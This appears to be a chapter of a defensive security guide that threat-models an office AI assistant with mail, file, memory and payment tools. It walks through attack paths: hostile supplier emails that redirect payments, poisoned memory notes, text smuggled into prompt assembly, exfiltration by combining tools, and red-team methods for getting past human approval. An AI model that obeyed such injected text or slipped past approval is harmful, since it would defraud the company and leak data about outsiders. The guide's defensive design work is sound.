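Microsoft tells teams to begin with assets and not with attacks, but its two lists of assets differ. The February guidance includes users' safety and the integrity of instructions, prompts and contextual data. The Secure Future Initiative page names neither of these, although it adds the correctness of responses. The company needs all of them:

- **Money**, which the assistant can pay out.
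- **Private data**, including mail, contracts, the payroll and the employees' own questions.
- **The integrity of instructions.** If someone alters the rule against payments without a contract, every later payment is at risk.
- **The integrity of actions**, meaning that the assistant pays and writes to the people its user intended.
- **Correct answers**, and the trust that employees place in them.
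- **Users' safety.** An employee might ask what a supplier's data sheet says about a cleaning solvent, and a wrong answer could injure her.
- **People outside the company.** Customers and suppliers trust mail from the company's address, so an attacker who controls the assistant could use it to trick them.

The last of these comes from *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), a threat-modelling method for agents. *MATRA* also makes abstract assets concrete. For each one, the analyst asks the business how bad it would be if a particular threat source compromised the asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The answer is low, moderate or high, where high means that recovery would be slow or might be impossible. The finance director can answer this for payments far better than the IT department.

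The integrity of the assistant's instructions matters more than their secrecy, which the company can't count on. Brauchler gives the example of a chatbot that reveals a password from its system message when someone asks in the right way. The company should therefore keep passwords and keys out of the context window.

### What the assistant must never do

Microsoft wants every team to set "never do" boundaries, because some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit. It gives no examples of such boundaries and doesn't say how to enforce them. The Replit case suggests that listing them in the system message isn't enough, so each boundary needs a rule in ordinary software.

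| The assistant must never | What enforces this |
|---|---|
| Pay an account that the finance department hasn't verified | The payment software checks the finance department's supplier register. |
| Pay out more than 3,000 euros a day | The bank applies a cap to the assistant's account. |
| Send the contents of a file to someone who may not open that file | The mail software compares the recipients with the file's permissions. |
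| Change its own instructions, permissions or logs | Its account has no write access to them. |
| Save a standing rule that its user didn't write | The memory software rejects notes based on other sources. |

People can still do some of these things themselves, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. The third rule also needs some preparation, because the assistant can't write to the printer about a wrong total unless the company has listed the printer as a permitted reader of the printer's contract.

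The staff might want to add "never give dangerous advice" as a boundary, but it can only be a goal because no software can reliably recognise dangerous advice. For the solvent question, the company could display the supplier's original data sheet next to the answer, though an employee in a hurry may still read only the answer.

### Who can write to the context window

The next step is to list every source of text and the people who could have written it.

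| Source | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The IT department |
| Tool descriptions | The IT department and the firms that supply the tools |
| The employee's message | The employee, or whoever wrote the text she pasted or the link she clicked |
| Email and attachments | Anyone |
| Company files | Every colleague with write access, and anyone who takes over one of their accounts |
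| Saved notes | The assistant, using text from any of the other sources |
| Results from the payment tool | The bank, and sometimes strangers |

The last row is easy to overlook. If the tool returns a list of recent transactions, a stranger can add text to that list by sending the company one cent with a message in the payment reference.

Attackers have begun to carry out the attack in the email row. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails meant to manipulate both the reader and her AI assistant.

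Slides from the security conference TROOPERS recommend no trust for any input channel, "even tool descriptions". That is a good default for mail, but the assistant has to take instructions from somebody. The company decides to accept instructions from the IT department and the employee, and to treat everything else as information. It also decides that text the employee has pasted doesn't count as her own if the software can detect the paste, which it won't always be able to do.

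### How the software assembles the prompt

Microsoft calls prompt assembly "a first-class security boundary". It warns that AI systems often fail between components, where each part relies on a check that no other part performs. In the office assistant, the software that assembles the prompt fetches, converts, shortens and joins text, and each of these steps can go wrong.

Joining can blur the line between two fields. If the software puts the sender's name, the subject and the date on separate lines, a sender who includes a line break in her name can add a false line that seems to come from the software. Brauchler calls this parameter smuggling. Shortening can remove instructions. Brauchler describes systems that ignore everything beyond a length limit, so a very long attachment can push any instructions placed after it past that limit.

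Fetching can also bring in text that nobody searched for. In one *MemoryDojo* example, a memory system retrieved 12 facts that matched a request, then added seven linked records of earlier events. The poisoned text came with the linked records, so a check of the 12 facts alone would have missed it.

The company therefore puts its check just before the model runs. The software lists every piece of text in the window, where it came from and who could have written it. It leaves out any piece without a recorded source, and it reserves space for the IT department's instructions so that other text can't push them out. It saves the list in the log and uses it again when the model outputs a tool call, much as information-flow control does.

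The Secure Future Initiative page tells teams to isolate external inputs from system instructions, but the isolation ends when one model reads both. Brauchler proposes using a second model for outside text, as in Willison's design, though he says this doesn't solve the problem in every case. The company uses a second model to summarize mail from strangers, where the software can show the summary directly to the employee.

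### What each tool could do in an attacker's hands

Brauchler argues that a language model can be an asset, a control or a threat actor in a threat model. As an asset, it needs protection from people who would steal it or waste its computing time. It is a control wherever the company relies on its judgement, for example to notice a fake invoice. He considers it a threat actor because anyone who can get text to it may be able to direct it, and he would deny it any access that an attacker shouldn't have.

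Like the rule from Willison and Bista, this would rule out the office assistant if taken literally, but it works well as a question: what is the worst an attacker could do with this tool?

| Tool | Worst outcome alone | Worst outcome with another tool |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | A stranger's text misleads the employee. | With sending, password-reset codes reach an attacker, who takes over other accounts. |
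| Search files | Confidential text enters the context window. | With sending, it leaves the company. |
| Save notes | Later answers are wrong. | With paying, the same theft happens every month. |
| Send mail | The assistant defrauds customers in the employee's name. | With searching, the fraud quotes real contracts. |
| Pay invoices | The company loses money up to the daily cap. | With sending, a false confirmation delays discovery. |

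The last column matters because tools that are harmless separately can be used together to steal data, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. Five tools make ten pairs, and a sixth would add another five.

Van hamme and colleagues show how a safeguard for one tool can leave the overall risk unchanged. They modelled a developer who runs a booking website and lets an agent answer customers' email. A malicious customer wants other customers' records, and she needs to steer the model and to get the data out. An attacker will choose the easiest way to do each, but both have to work:

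likelihood = min( easiest way to steer the model, easiest way to get data out )

The researchers rated both high, which gave the maximum risk score of 9. They then considered running the agent's commands in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, without network access. The score stayed at 9 because the email tool and the chat program worked outside the sandbox and could still send data out. Restricting email recipients to an approved list and removing suspicious links from the agent's answers lowered the second rating to low and the score to 3. The first rating stayed high because the agent's job is to read customers' mail.

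These scores come from expert judgement, and nobody attacked a working system to check them. The argument about the missing routes doesn't depend on the scores, though. It means the company has to restrict the office assistant's mail tool, the program that displays its answers, and any commands it can run.

### What the assistant stores, and when it comes back

Saved notes return to the context window at the start of a session or when a search finds them. Summaries of long tasks return as soon as the window fills up. Sent mail can also return, which is less obvious. If a stranger's text influences an email the assistant writes, a search next month may find that email in the employee's sent folder, where it looks like something she wrote. The company therefore has the software mark every message the assistant wrote.

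Notes can last a long time. In another *MemoryDojo* example, an instruction from an email entered memory in the first session and was still first in the list of memories that the software supplied before session 20. As *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a detector that examines one turn at a time can't cover both the turn when a memory is planted and the turn when it is used. The company numbers each note and logs the number when the software saves the note and whenever a later tool call follows from a session that contained it.

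Microsoft (2026) recommends much the same in an article on memory: recording the source before saving anything, enforcing access rules outside the model, and checking a note again before using it. The article also updates what Microsoft said in its April documentation, that memory changes didn't appear in audit logs. By June, the company said that 365 Copilot recorded them. The article describes a complete trail, from the original document to the later effect, as a goal.

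Nguyen and colleagues list rollback among OWASP's controls for memory. If the company finds a false note from 3 March, it can restore the notes as they were on 2 March, but this won't recover any money the assistant has paid since.

### Who, or what, could cause harm

The obvious threat actor is a thief who writes to the assistant. Another is a colleague who is dishonest or whose account a thief has taken over.

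A third possible attacker is an ordinary business looking for an advantage. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 prompts for planting recommendations, which came from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor. The printer might do the same without thinking of itself as an attacker.

Honest employees belong on the list too. Microsoft describes people who overestimate what an AI system can do, use it for something its designers never intended, or rely on it too much. The Secure Future Initiative page lists over-reliance as a risk, but it tells teams to map misuse "based on adversarial intent", which would leave these employees out.

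The last actor is the model, which can cause harm without any attacker. In a hypothetical example from Van hamme and colleagues, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a database command that leaves out the "unpaid" condition, so it cancels everybody's old bookings. Customers receive cancellation notices and the payment system tries to refund them. The researchers rate this risk 6 out of 9 and lower it to 3 by giving the agent read-only access to the database.

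### Four paths through the assistant

A team can approve every component of a system and still miss an attack. Schneider's *Threat modeling agentic AI* describes a review in which an email assistant's mailbox, search, model and tools each pass, but the attack consists of legitimate steps that run through all of them. The table follows four such attacks from beginning to end.

| | Hostile supplier email | Poisoned memory | Compromised colleague's file | Ambiguous request |
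|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry** | An invoice in the printer's name gives a thief's account number and tells the assistant to skip the contract check. | A shared document tells the assistant to remember a new address for receipts. | A thief using a colleague's account adds an instruction to a delivery schedule. | The employee writes "deal with the printer's invoices", meaning that the assistant should check them. |
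| **Permitted steps** | Read mail, pay an invoice | Read a file, save a note, load it next week, send receipts | Search files, read contracts, send them to the colleague | Search mail, read the contract, pay three invoices |
| **Harm** | The company pays the thief. | A stranger gets a copy of every receipt. | The thief gets contracts that the colleague may not open. | The company pays an invoice that it was disputing. |
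| **Safeguard** | The software pays only accounts in the supplier register, and only amounts that the contract allows. | The software saves rules only from the employee's own messages and sends receipts only to addresses in the staff directory. | The software checks that the recipient may open every file used. | The software lists the payments and waits for approval. |
| **Residual risk** | A registered supplier overcharges within the contract's limit. | The employee clicks a prepared link, so the false rule counts as her own message. | The thief gets whatever the colleague could already open. | The employee approves the list without noticing the disputed invoice. |
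| **Sign** | The log shows a blocked payment to an unknown account. | The log shows a rejected note, or a receipt blocked on its way to an outside address. | The assistant sends files to a colleague who hadn't asked the employee for them. | The assistant makes more payments in one session than usual. |

A list of approved recipients would not have helped in the third path, because the colleague is on it. The company needs the stricter rule, which depends on what each recipient may read.

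Only the fourth path depends on a person's approval. Microsoft's February guidance recommends approval for high-risk or irreversible actions. But *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes a year of tests by Microsoft's red team, whose job is to attack the company's systems, and getting around human approval was the failure the team exploited most consistently. The testers wore people down with repeated requests, or reached a harmful result through steps that each seemed too minor to review. The report gives no success rates.

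The red team recommends splitting combined actions before asking for approval, basing the description on the tool calls rather than the agent's account, and making approval stricter for actions that are hard to undo. The company follows this advice by showing three separate payments with their amounts. Approval is also more likely to work in the fourth path than in the others, because nobody is trying to deceive the employee and she knows what she meant.

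The Secure Future Initiative page includes among its success measures that logs reveal misuse before users report it. That measure is reasonable for the first three paths. In the fourth, the log shows three valid payments to a registered supplier, so the employee's complaint may well be the first clear sign that something went wrong.

### A payment tool without an account number

In the original design, the model copied an amount and an account number from the supplier's email into the payment call. The company had planned to make this safer by instructing the model to look for suspicious invoices. That would have relied on the model as a security control, even though attackers can choose every word it reads.

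Tracing the paths leads the company to remove the account number field instead, because a hostile email and a false note about bank details both do their damage through it. The new payment call contains only the supplier's number in the register and the invoice number. Ordinary software looks up the account, just as the web shop's developers stopped altered prices by looking prices up in the shop's own database. However an attacker words her email, the assistant has no way to pass on her account number.

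If someone now sends a fake invoice in the printer's name, the money goes to the real printer, and the company can ask for it back. The assistant also no longer needs saved account numbers, so the memory software can reject any note that contains one.

The new design is somewhat less convenient. When a supplier is new or has changed banks, a finance employee has to call the supplier and update the register before the invoice can be paid. Thieves will try to fool that employee instead, but this is an old kind of fraud, and it is easier to train a few people in finance to resist it than to train everyone who uses the assistant.

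### What triggers a review

Microsoft says that teams should review their threat models "often, not just once", but it doesn't say what should prompt a review. Busy teams can easily postpone something that is due "often", so the company names particular events:

- **A new or changed tool.** The staff add it to the table of worst outcomes and check it with each existing tool. A new description counts as a change, because the model reads it. Microsoft's red team advises companies to fix the version of every outside tool definition and watch for changes.
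- **A new model.** The staff repeat their attack tests and reconsider every tool, a step that AISI took too late.
- **A new source of text, or new writers for an old one.** If the company connects the assistant to a calendar, anyone who can send an invitation can write to the context window. If it opens a shared folder to contractors, the source stays the same but more people can write to it.
- **A looser limit**, such as a higher daily cap or an action that no longer needs approval.
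- **An incident or a warning sign**, including an attack that the software blocked.

The company also sets a date, six months ahead, because attackers can improve their methods while the assistant stays the same.

### When the feature should not ship

Six government security agencies from five countries issued joint guidance on agents in May 2026, according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency. The guidance advises organisations to begin with "clearly defined low‑risk tasks" (quoted by ASIS International) and warns against broad or unrestricted access (reported by TechInformed). The company could therefore limit the assistant to summarising and drafting at first, and add payments after collecting a few months of logs.

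Starting small doesn't settle which features to leave out for good. Microsoft says that a team should rethink a feature if it can't defend it without unacceptable harm, but doesn't define "unacceptable" or say who decides. Microsoft claims that traditional threat modelling assumes teams can remove risks completely. That is hard to reconcile with its older advice to continue until the remaining threats are acceptable, which also requires someone to decide how much risk is too much.

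A company can't base this decision on a risk score. On Van hamme and colleagues' scale, a high-impact scenario never scores below 3, even if a safeguard removes a step the attack needs, as read-only access did for the cancelled bookings. A company that shipped only features that scored below 3 would have to reject anything that could ever do serious harm.

A more useful test is to assume that the injection works and look at the worst result the software still permits. If only the model's good behaviour prevents an action on the "never do" list, the feature should not ship. It also should not ship if the harm would be irreversible and would fall on people who never agreed to the risk, such as customers whose records leak. If nobody would notice the harm, the company couldn't stop it from happening again, so it should wait to ship the feature until it has better logs.

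Payments to registered suppliers pass this test. At worst, a supplier overcharges within the limits of its contract and the daily cap. The company itself bears that loss, which appears in its accounts.

Suppose the finance department is tired of calling suppliers and asks for another feature that lets the assistant update the register when a supplier emails to say it has changed banks. A stranger could then redirect the next payment by email, with only the model's judgement to prevent the theft. The feature should not ship, even if the model judges every such email correctly in the company's tests.
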